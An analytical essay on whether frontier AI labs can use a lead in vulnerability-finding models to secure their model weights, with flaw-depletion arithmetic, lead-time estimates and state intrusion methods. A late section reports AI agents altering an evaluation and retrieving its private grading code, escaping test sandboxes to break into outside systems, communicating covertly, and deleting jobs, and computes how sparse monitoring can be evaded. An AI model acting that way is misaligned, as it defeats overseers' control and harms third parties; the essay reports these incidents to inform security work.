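The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new AI model can find N flaws in an organisation's software, and the organisation removes a share r of the remaining flaws each month. When attackers get an equally good model after T months, the number of flaws left is

N(1 − r)^T

If N is 1,000, r is 20 percent and T is six months, about 262 flaws remain. The table shows how this changes with other values of r and T.

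| Share removed each month | Left after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 729 | 531 | 282 |
| 20% | 512 | 262 | 69 |
| 34% | 287 | 83 | 7 |
| 60% | 64 | 4 | 0 |

Monthly fix rates of 10 and 34 percent both occur in practice. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's record in finding and fixing flaws, gives figures for two automated testing programmes from before language models. Developers fixed 71 percent of reports from OSS-Fuzz within 90 days, or about 34 percent a month. For syzbot, which reports Linux kernel bugs in bulk, the figure was 26 percent, or about 10 percent a month. At those rates, the faster team fixes the same share in three months as the slower one does in a year.

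Developers also keep adding flaws. If new code brings c flaws a month, the number left is

N(1 − r)^T + c × (1 − (1 − r)^T) / r

If 20 new flaws appear each month, 336 remain after six months, compared with 262 if none appear. However long the lead lasts, the number never falls below c/r, the number of new flaws a month divided by the share fixed each month. Here that minimum is 100, and faster fixing or code with fewer new flaws can lower it.

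Suppose the lab gets a better model every six months, each model finds 1,000 flaws that its predecessors missed, and new code adds none. A team that removes 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month has 262 left at the end of the first six months, 331 after a year and 349 after 18 months. This end-of-period number levels off at about 355, so the team never catches up, but its backlog eventually stops growing.

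That result depends on the team fixing a constant share of the flaws, which means 200 in the first month and only 66 in the sixth. Real teams are more likely to have a fixed capacity. A team that can fix 150 flaws a month has 100 left after the first round, 200 after the second and 300 after the third. At 170 a month, it would finish every round with none left. A small difference in capacity can decide whether a team stays ahead or falls steadily behind. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, writes that when a team falls behind, flaws pile up faster than people can sort them, and the team ends up fixing a random sample and hoping that nobody exploits the rest.

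### Why a few remaining flaws may be enough

Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw and being able to use it to reach what it wants. The chance that at least one flaw works is 93 percent with 262 flaws left, 57 percent with 83 left, and 4 percent with four left. An organisation that has removed three quarters of its flaws may therefore be hardly safer.

Layers of defence improve the defender's odds. If the flaws are split evenly between two layers and the attacker needs one from each, its chance of getting in with 262 flaws left is 54 percent, down from 93 percent with a single layer. With 83 left, it is 12 percent instead of 57. Removing flaws therefore cuts the attacker's chance by a much larger proportion when no single flaw is enough to get in.

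Attackers have never needed many flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, and that one company offered $5 million to $7 million for ways to break into an iPhone. A state willing to pay that much for one way in will keep trying even if most of the others have closed.

Some fixes also fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7 percent did not fully remove the flaw. At that rate, if a team believed it had fixed 738 of its 1,000 flaws, about 50 of the 738 would still be open.

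### Whether the flaws will run out

If the supply of flaws is limited, later AI models will find fewer and even a slow team can catch up. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that "The defects are finite" and that defenders can eventually find them all. Mozilla's engineers argue that there is a limit to how complicated a browser flaw can be, because people design browsers in separate parts so that they can reason about them. Mythos Preview could find every kind of flaw that people find, and an elite researcher could have found everything it discovered. Mozilla therefore doesn't expect future models to discover entirely new kinds of flaw.

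In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) calls the number of flaws in complex software "effectively inexhaustible", at least while developers write it as they do now. He and Mozilla may disagree less than it seems. A program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, but that number may be too large for anyone to find them all during a lead of several months.

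In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin, who has worked with Epoch AI on Mythos Preview's abilities, roughly estimates that this model, earlier models and older tools had together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the programs they searched. If so, all later models combined could find at most 43 percent as many severe flaws in the same code as had already been found. Chauvin reasons that severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right code, and that nobody had looked for flaws in most of that code before.

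Results from Firefox weakly support this. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws for one release in April, and OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more, fewer than a third as many. But the two companies may not have searched equally hard, and some of the 81 may be in newer code.

Public records show no decline yet in newly published flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 from January to October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often from July to October as they had in 2025. This proves that there were many old flaws left to find, but not how many remain. Schneier (2026) expects the numbers to keep rising and then fall as models run out of flaws to find, but doesn't know when.

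Earlier research was divided too. A 2005 study found no clear sign that mature software was running out of flaws, while a 2006 study found a decline in flaws in OpenBSD after years of careful review.

In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposed using the age of newly found flaws to judge whether tools have found nearly all the old ones. If they have, new finds should be in recently written code. In April, the flaws found in his own program, curl, weren't getting younger.

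By the autumn, the evidence from curl was mixed. Of the 45 flaws that Anthropic reported in November, the maintainers confirmed only five, all of low severity, and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). But months of AI searches had not removed every serious flaw from this small and unusually well-inspected program. A month before Anthropic's report, the project had hurried out a release because someone had reported a "rather significant" flaw, and the release also fixed 21 less serious ones (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

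### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Fixing a flaw hurts an attacker only if the attacker has found it or would have found it later. Chauvin describes an attacker's arsenal as the flaws it has found minus those that defenders have also found. When people searched for flaws, the two sides rarely found the same ones. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held zero-days each year.

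AI models probably make attackers and defenders more likely to find the same flaws, especially when both use the same model. Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks in 2026, and attackers tried to exploit it before the details were due to become public. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with an AI model as if it were already public.

There is less evidence about different models. *QuiLL* (2025) found that several older models detected many of the same known flaws and missed some of the same ones. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found a similar pattern in fixing flaws. Of 56 flaws given to 14 models, only two could be fixed by exactly one model. But the overlap isn't complete. A security engineer who spent a week on curl in June, presumably with OpenAI's models, listed 22 further issues, according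 to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The project soon confirmed one of them as a security flaw.

A lab can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many flaws in a program remain undiscovered. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* explains the method, which biologists use to count animals. Suppose they catch 41 frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go. If they later catch 62 frogs and six have marks, the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6 = 424 frogs. Similarly, if one AI model finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the program has about 200 flaws. The two models have found 140, so about 60 remain.

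The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both models find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. A lab could still learn something useful by running the best open-weight models on its own code, because an attacker with the same models would probably find many of the same flaws. The lab would learn much less about what a human expert or a later model might find.

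### Whether AI-written code adds fewer flaws or more

So far, much AI-written software has been insecure. In *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, jericho (2026) counted 265 published flaws in the agent framework OpenClaw in 69 days. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, blames both the models and the people using them, who often don't understand security. He thinks it is unknown how much models will improve at writing secure code. Mozilla adds that AI-written programs might become too complicated for people to understand, which would undermine Mozilla's reason for expecting flaws to run out.

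Chauvin is more optimistic and expects new code to ship largely free of flaws once developers have models check it before release. Both views could be right about different developers. A company that checks every change may add fewer flaws than it did before AI, while someone who publishes whatever a model writes adds many.

Developers can also prevent whole types of flaw at once. Gaynor once helped a team whose old program built every database query in a way that let outsiders insert their own commands. The team wrote one safe function for queries, moved every query to it and banned all other methods. This removed thousands of flaws in a week or two and kept them from coming back. In the calculation above, such a change cuts N in one step and lowers c permanently.

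Rewriting software in a language that rules out memory errors, a popular proposal, helps some programs more than others. By Stenberg's count, it would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 flaws confirmed in curl so far in 2026.

### Who gains when both sides improve

Better models can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose each side finds a share x of all flaws, independently of the other, and defenders fix everything they find. The share that attackers can use is then

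x(1 − x)

If attackers and defenders each find 10 percent of the flaws, attackers can use the 9 percent that only they have found. This share peaks at 25 percent when each side finds half, then falls to 9 percent when each finds 90 percent and to 1 percent when each finds 99 percent. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the share is smaller at every stage.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe that reached the same conclusion about investment. When both sides spend little, spending more helps attackers, but it helps defenders once both sides spend a lot. Murphy and Stone point out that many organisations never spend enough to reach the point where more spending favours defenders. In a British survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many of these "trailing-edge"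 organisations have relied on not being worth a skilled attacker's time, and AI makes attacking them cheaper.

Anthropic hopes Project Glasswing will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders". It expects models to write fixes, check new code before release, run test attacks and rebuild old programs in safer languages. These measures could bring a well-run organisation past the stage where better models help attackers more than defenders. Chauvin's estimate of 70 to 80 percent suggests that some heavily searched programs are already past it. But the advantage can be permanent only for organisations that keep doing this work with each new model, and those that Murphy and Stone describe have trouble even installing updates.

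An October 2025 paper in the *Cybersecurity AI* series compared AI attackers and defenders that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. In 23 matches of 15 minutes each, two teams each had one agent defend a computer and another attack the opponent's identical computer. Defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of cases, while attackers broke into the computer in 28.3 percent, a statistically significant difference.

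The defenders' advantage disappeared under stricter scoring. Only 23.9 percent of defenders fixed a flaw and kept their services fully available, and 15.2 percent also kept the attacker out. Neither figure differed significantly from the 28.3 percent of attackers who broke in. But with 46 team results, the test could easily have missed a real advantage for attackers, who broke in 13 times while defenders met the strictest standard seven times.

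The defenders in these matches resemble a lab that wasted its lead and started work only when attackers already had an equal model. A lab that uses its lead has months to test its fixes, which should prevent many of the outages for which these defenders lost points. The result therefore shows the danger of waiting until the lead has ended more than it shows how much a lead helps.

### What computing costs each side

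Withers argues that rising computing costs could favour attackers. The best models give better results when they run for longer, so a defender has to pay for a long search of everything it owns, while an attacker can spend its whole budget on a few targets. For example, a company with $10 million to search 1,000 programs can spend $10,000 on each. An attacker with $1 million can choose ten of them and spend $100,000 on each.

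Withers doesn't claim this will happen. It depends on how much future models gain from longer searches, and it matters most against attackers with plenty of money. He also notes that the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a search costs about a third as much after six months. A defender who can't afford a full search when a model first comes out may therefore be able to afford one by the time attackers have an equally capable model.

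For most defenders, people cost more than computing. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of an accepted fix by adding the costs of finding possible flaws, checking them, and preparing and reviewing fixes, then dividing by the number of real flaws. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $20,000, and each takes four hours to check at $150 an hour. If half are real and each of those takes ten more hours to fix and review, the total is $1.37 million, of which the model accounts for 1.5 percent. Attackers don't pay for fixes, so they would keep this advantage even if computing were free.

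### How a lab differs from the average defender

A frontier lab has plenty of computing power and relatively few systems that guard its weights. If it spent the same $10 million on 20 critical systems, each would get $500,000. An attacker who spent $1 million on one of them would outspend the lab on that system by only two to one, probably with a weaker model.

A lab also owns much of its code. Lbath and colleagues found that flaws published by the makers of the affected software increased 2.8 times in 2026, while those published by third parties increased 1.6 times. This suggests that organisations that can search and fix their own code have gained the most from AI. The researchers advise anyone with early access to a restricted model to start with their most exposed code.

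Concentrating on a few systems can change a lab's result more than a longer lead would. Suppose only 50 of a lab's 1,000 flaws could help someone reach the weights, and its best engineers remove 60 percent of the remaining ones each month. After six months, the expected number left is 0.2. An average defender that starts with 1,000 flaws, removes 10 percent of the remaining ones each month and adds 20 new ones would still have about 625.

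New code then becomes the lab's main problem. If its engineers introduce five flaws a month into these critical systems, about eight will be open at any time, however many new models the lab gets. If each open flaw has a 1 percent chance of giving an attacker a way in, the attacker's overall chance is about 8 percent. If the lab checked every change before using it and cut new flaws to one a month, about two would be open, and the attacker's chance would fall to about 2 percent.

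## Whether the lead is long enough to secure a lab

A lab with only two open flaws in its critical software can still lose its model weights through an employee, a supplier or a badly guarded building. Those weaknesses usually take longer to fix than a mistake in code, so whether a lead of several months is long enough depends on how much the lab still has to change.

### How secure the labs are now

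On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND security level that should stop criminal groups but not skilled state hackers. The newspaper attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that even SL3 was "well below what you need" against a state like China. Reuters could not independently confirm the report.

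Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since someone outside the company can't test, for example, whether an alarm goes off when an employee copies a very large file. But RAND could have missed serious weaknesses as easily as good defences, so the rating may be too high or too low.

Anthropic's own account isn't much more favourable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, includes an appendix on how the company protects its models' weights. The protections follow an internal standard called ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the standard covers cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states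 that attack with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers.

The standard at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the update log for the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its models (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. RAND expects a system at SL3 to withstand disloyal employees, so the exclusion could help explain a rating just below that level.

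A lead in models helps with only one of these two exclusions. A stronger model can find the flaws that a chain of zero-days would exploit and help fix them, but it can't stop an employee who has permission to handle the weights.

An independent review with full access would settle much of the disagreement about the rating. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk reports. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

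### What it takes to get past SL3

SL4 requires twice as many independent layers of security as SL3, and SL5 requires twice as many as SL4. Removing flaws strengthens an existing layer but doesn't add another, so a lab can't reach SL4 just by finding and fixing flaws in its code. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. These measures could slow the development of new models.

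Anthropic's list of its current protections shows where the work of securing a lab starts. The August report describes ten controls, by ai.rud.is's count. Two people have to approve access to the model weights, computers run only approved programs, and anyone using a powerful cloud account has to prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its systems. It redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how completely those six work.

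The limit on outgoing data can work even when other layers of defense fail. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need about 23 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the lab a chance to notice. The limit works against a thief who got in through an unknown flaw, a stolen password or a bribed employee, as long as the thief can't switch it off or carry the weights out on a drive.

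A lab can set such a limit without a frontier model, but it can use one to search for flaws in the device that enforces the limit, or for forgotten connections that bypass it.

Other measures depend more on people, equipment and buildings. Anthropic's October 2024 list of planned protections included buying employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers and searching its offices for hidden surveillance devices. The table sorts the main kinds of work by how much a strong model can help.

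| Measure | What a strong model can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the lab's own code | Finding flaws and drafting fixes | Review and testing by engineers |
| Settings and permissions | Comparing what people may do with what they actually do | Deciding who needs access |
| Monitoring | Reading logs and picking out unusual activity | Investigating alerts |
| Suppliers' software | Searching code the lab can read | Waiting for the supplier's fix |
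| Staff vetting | Sorting documents | Interviews and background checks |
| Isolated networks | Planning the layout and finding stray connections | Moving machines and changing how researchers work |
| Hardware | Checking designs and firmware, if the maker shares them | Ordering, delivery and replacement |
| Buildings | Very little | Construction, guards and searches |

A strong model may help with the slow measures mostly by making them less disruptive. Isolation disrupts research because researchers run experiments on the weights every day. Anthropic's 2024 plan was to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. If a model can write and maintain good tools of this kind, the lab can take direct access away from more people without stopping their research.

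Some useful protections can be set up quickly. The same plan included fake weights, which are files that look valuable but that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Accessing one exposes an intruder, whichever flaw or password they used to get in. A model could produce convincing decoys, with matching documents, in an afternoon.

### Comparing the lead with the work

The time a lab has to spare for a measure is

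(B + L − E) − (find + fix + install)

B is how long the lab uses the model before releasing it publicly. L is the capability lag of open-weight models, which testers count from release dates. E is the length of any early access a state gets to its domestic models. All three are in weeks.

A low estimate of the lead is 16 weeks (3 + 17 − 4). This is the three weeks for which there is evidence of testing GPT-5 before its launch, plus a lag of four months, minus a month of early access for the state. A high estimate is 45 weeks (15 + 30). This is the 15 weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, plus a lag of seven months, with no early access for the state. Anthropic actually had Mythos Preview for 26 weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which falls between the two estimates.

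The next table subtracts the time each measure needs. A negative number means that attackers catch up before the lab has finished.

| Measure | Weeks needed | Short estimate (16 weeks) | Mythos Preview (26 weeks) | Long estimate (45 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting settings and permissions | 4 | 12 | 22 | 41 |
| Fixing the lab's own critical code and improving monitoring | 8 | 8 | 18 | 37 |
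| Getting a supplier's product fixed | 19 | −3 | 7 | 26 |
| Vetting everyone who can reach the weights | 30 | −14 | −4 | 15 |
| Moving the weights to an isolated network | 52 | −36 | −26 | −7 |
| Replacing hardware or buildings | 104 | −88 | −78 | −59 |

Only the figure for suppliers has much data behind it. Before they had early access, the Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to fix a reported flaw, and the table adds a week to find the flaw and two weeks to install the fix. The other figures are assumptions. Mozilla's record month makes eight weeks for a lab's own code look achievable, but only if the lab treats the work as urgent. A lab that could isolate its weights in nine months instead of a year would finish within the long estimate of the lead, but not within the other two.

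Even on the short estimate of the lead, the lab would have time to fix most of the flaws in its own software, though some would remain. The lab in the earlier example starts with 50 critical flaws and removes 60 percent of the remaining ones each month, so it would still have between one and two after 16 weeks. It would have to rely on the data limit and the decoys to protect it against those.

Suppliers are the borderline case, and whether they fix their products in time depends largely on when they get the model. A supplier that started on April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was already six weeks behind Anthropic. If it needed 19 weeks, it finished one week before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A supplier that joined in the June expansion and needed as long would have finished about seven weeks after the weights came out. Giving suppliers the model a month earlier helps them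 finish in time as much as adding a month to the lab's lead would.

The slow measures take longer than the lead lasts, but they don't depend on having a better model. A lab can build an isolated network with today's tools, and the network will be as useful against a state with an equal model as against one with a weaker model. If the lab waits for its next model before starting such projects, it can't expect to finish them during its lead. If the work takes two years and each lead lasts six months, the lab will have to rely on its faster measures alone for about four leads.

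The sum also assumes that no intruder is already inside the lab, able to take the weights before any of this work is done.

### How fast Anthropic has actually moved

Anthropic published its list of planned protections in October 2024 and said many were already in place. Twenty-six months later, the company was still at or just below SL3, if the reported rating is right. That is more than four times as long as its lead with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had chosen to defend against a narrower set of attackers, so this doesn't prove that SL4 takes years. But the company also gained models that were much better at finding flaws during those months, and they evidently didn't get it far past SL3.

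Anthropic's work toward the higher levels is still partly research. A roadmap it introduced in February 2026 included a goal to launch "moonshot R&D projects to achieve unprecedented levels of security", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched them. GovAI points out that the roadmap's goals are not firm commitments, and the launch of a research project gives little indication of when it will protect anything.

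The one direct clue to how long Anthropic takes to fix its own systems comes from an employee of the testing group METR, who spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways around the software that monitors how Anthropic's staff use its models. The tester found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by the August report, according to ai.rud.is. Fixing them all has therefore taken longer than the short estimate of 16 weeks, though this case is probably slower than most because weaknesses in a monitoring system may need a redesign instead of a patch.

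The amount of work is growing too. ai.rud.is relays three trends that Anthropic expects to make its weights harder to protect:

- The company is adding computers at several providers, some with less mature security than others.
- Better models strengthen attackers faster than companies improve their defences.
- Stricter customer checks and protections against distillation make other ways of getting a model's abilities more expensive, so theft becomes more attractive.

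A lab that blocks distillers may gain a longer lead over everyone who relies on distillation, but if the third trend holds, it also gives states more reason to steal its weights.

### Making the lead longer

A lab can lengthen its lead with a model by never releasing it. Anthropic has an internal model called Model 2, which its staff use heavily for coding and other work. The company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Distillers can't query a model that nobody outside the lab can use, so B in the sum has no end.

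The benefit depends on how much better the in-house model is. thezvi estimates that Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on one combined index. By that measure, an attacker who matched Mythos 5 would be close behind Model 2. But thezvi thinks the index understates the difference, and on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. No public results show how well Model 2 finds or exploits flaws. Keeping a model in-house also prevents suppliers from using it, and the lab can't fix their products alone.

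A lab could also slow down. In early December, Anthropic postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before staff can use newly trained frontier models for research, EconoTimes reported. If the wait allows security work, the lab could use those two weeks to have the new model search the systems that guard its own weights for vulnerabilities. That would add little to the total but put the most urgent work first.

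A pause in training gives a lab's security staff more time before they have to guard an even more valuable model, but it doesn't lengthen the lead the lab gets from its existing models, because attackers keep improving theirs. In its later assessment of security incidents, Anthropic wrote that alignment and security must "mature faster than capabilities advance" and gave this as a reason to support coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace of development. Coordination matters because a lab that slows down alone gives up part of its lead.

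### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Findings about cryptography provide a real case for checking these estimates. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that recent discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. In a joint statement on Anthropic's *Security* page the same day, eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to move to post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, according to Faisal. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reported that US authorities also said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread.

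Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a separate statement, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and did not name the algorithms. They wrote that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, and both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

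In this case, the head start worked much as its supporters hope. The labs' private models found a serious problem, apparently before anyone else had published it, and the labs began to protect themselves without revealing the details. Nobody had to invent or test a new fix during the lead, because the American standards institute NIST had already published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024.

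Even so, the switch may take until the end of June, almost 30 weeks after the announcement. That is far longer than the short estimate of the lead (16 weeks), a little longer than the 26 weeks Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, and well within the long estimate (45 weeks). Part of the lead had also passed before the announcement, because the models must already have been in use when they found the weaknesses. Two of the world's best-equipped technology companies may therefore need most of a typical lead just to install a ready-made fix, even with a strong reason to hurry.

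The estimates fit this case only loosely. They cover the lag in hacking and general skills, and an open-weight model might take longer to match a new mathematical discovery. But a state can also use its own mathematicians, and it now knows from the labs' announcement that there is something to find and that the search is worth funding. The announcement still helped attackers much less than a published fix would have.

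### Why recorded traffic stays exposed

Switching to new encryption protects only what a lab sends afterwards. To set up an encrypted connection, two computers exchange messages that let both work out a shared secret key, which they then use to scramble everything else they send. Someone who taps the line can record the conversation but can't read it, because working out the key from the recorded messages would take far too long.

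A weakness in the mathematics of that exchange could let the eavesdropper go back to the recording, work out the key and read the rest. The lab can't prevent this by changing its software, because the eavesdropper already has the recording. ynet calls this "harvest now, decrypt later". According to Faisal, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

The lab therefore needs a much longer lead than it does for a software flaw. Let m be the months until the lab finishes the switch, a the months until an attacker can break the old encryption, and s the months for which a message has to stay secret. For a software flaw, the lab is safe if

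m < a

For everything sent up to the switch to stay safe, it needs

m + s < a

Suppose the switch takes a lab seven months and an attacker needs twelve. If the flaw were an ordinary one, the lab would fix it five months before the attacker could exploit it. But if the lab sends a research plan just before the switch is complete, and the plan has to stay secret for two years, the attacker can read it 19 months before those two years are up.

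The damage depends on what was in the traffic. A lab can replace passwords and keys, which makes an old recording of them useless, but it can't change a research idea it has already sent. Weights fall between these two cases. If a state recorded a model's weights as they moved between data centres, it might be able to read them a year later, when open-weight models could be just as good. Such a large transfer would also be difficult to record.

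The labs named no algorithms, so the public doesn't know whether the weaknesses affect key exchange. They may instead affect the cryptography that proves who sent a message or made a piece of software. An attacker could use such a weakness to pose as a trusted server or supplier, but not to read old conversations. In that case, the switch can fully protect the lab if it comes in time.

A state that broke into either company could also steal the findings themselves. It would then have the method without needing a model as capable as the one that found it. According to the reported ratings, neither company can reliably keep such a state out.

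### When the labs' own agents got loose

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that labs were not using their best models early enough to find weaknesses in their own systems. On July 19, five OpenAI agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved its private grading code, according to OpenAI's account, which thezvi quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

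Two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day to escape an isolated test environment and then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board.

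OpenAI had a model that could find the flaw in its test environment. It could have used the model to look for such flaws before relying on the environment to contain it. OpenAI had the capability before others did, which is the first premise of the head start, but this didn't help because nobody had used the capability on the test environment.

The incident is weaker evidence about state attackers. The agents started inside OpenAI's systems, which an outside hacker would first have to enter. Running commands on research computers is also different from reaching the weights, which a lab can keep behind further layers of security. The agents were closer to an insider with limited access, and Anthropic's standard does not cover sophisticated insiders of that kind.

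Anthropic's own incidents point to slow detection. Its models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment run by another company and broke into three organisations' systems. The earliest case was in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began to review its records on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, and published the three cases on July 30, so its search through about 141,000 test runs took no more than a week.

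The same was true of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview that spring. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw to get a key to the model and had access to it for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no weights.

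In both cases the lab took far longer to notice the problem than to deal with it. A model can read records quickly, but the lab has to collect them and pay for the model to read them. The August report shows that Anthropic's automated monitors check all of some kinds of internal model use, but only 0.2 percent of one kind and 0.02 percent of another. If a monitor checks a random 0.2 percent of requests, a misbehaving agent can send about 350 before there is a 50 percent chance that the monitor has checked any of them.

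According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent a loosely defined task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start helpers with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of its sensitive computers.

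These gaps are among the easier ones to close. A lab can log more activity and check a larger share of it in weeks, well within the short estimate. Labs didn't need a lead over attackers to do this, so the gaps reflect a lab's priorities more than its abilities.

### Whether the labs are doing enough

Anthropic says it is investing heavily to be able to stop the attackers it now treats as out of scope. Outsiders can't judge whether that investment is enough without figures for how much it spends, how many serious weaknesses it fixes, and how quickly it fixes them.

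Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the lead isn't long enough to secure a lab. She believes the labs' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match the dangers they describe. Mehta reports that Neuberger thinks the labs "could do a lot more" and that the government should require them to.

The labs themselves have described the time for defence as short. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other signatories warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Sabin (2026) reported in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that the signatories called on governments and technology companies to act now.

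Neuberger's case is strongest for the slow measures, such as isolated networks and restricted access. A lab already has a commercial reason to fix its code, because customers use some of it and the same models do much of the fixing. But these measures slow research, so a lab that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors. A legal requirement would slow all competing labs at once, except those the country can't regulate.

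Money alone would not be enough either. Rosen argues that the labs need classified assessments of what state hackers are doing and help from government specialists. A lab that knew which suppliers a foreign service was targeting could start with those, saving weeks that no model would have saved.

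## Why a better model does not remove intruders already inside

Suppose a state attacker enters a lab's network in March through a flaw in the device that lets staff connect from home. In June the lab's new model finds the flaw, and engineers fix it the same day. The fix stops other attackers from using the flaw, but by then the first one has an administrator's password and a second account that nobody has noticed, so it still has access.

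Persistence is an intruder's means of staying in a network. Eviction means removing the intruder and every way back in.

### How intruders stay after the flaw is gone

Stolen passwords are the simplest way to stay inside a network. The Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon relied mainly on them when it broke into American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. It had kept access to some victims for at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published by CISA, the NSA and the FBI in February 2024. The group also came back for newer passwords, and at one organisation it probably copied the database of all user accounts from three servers over four years. A routine password change there would have locked it out only until it made the next copy.

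A stolen signing key gives an intruder more access than a stolen password. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with its secret signing key. Anyone who has that key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts, even if those people change their passwords.

Intruders can also avoid bringing their own software. Volt Typhoon mostly used the administration tools already on its victims' machines, which left little malware for security products to find. In some cases, it may have used stolen passwords only during working hours to avoid setting off alarms.

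Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, changed its victims' equipment. It has been active since at least 2021, mainly against telecoms companies. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025) describes how the hackers added accounts and keys to routers, changed the lists of addresses the routers trust, and set up hidden connections to carry data out. The agencies had not seen the group use any zero-days. It got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, so a six-month lag in AI models would hardly have hindered it.

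Some implants sit in a device's firmware, which starts before the operating system. These implants can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system and all other software that runs above the firmware. They can also give false information to security software or an AI model that inspects the machine through the operating system.

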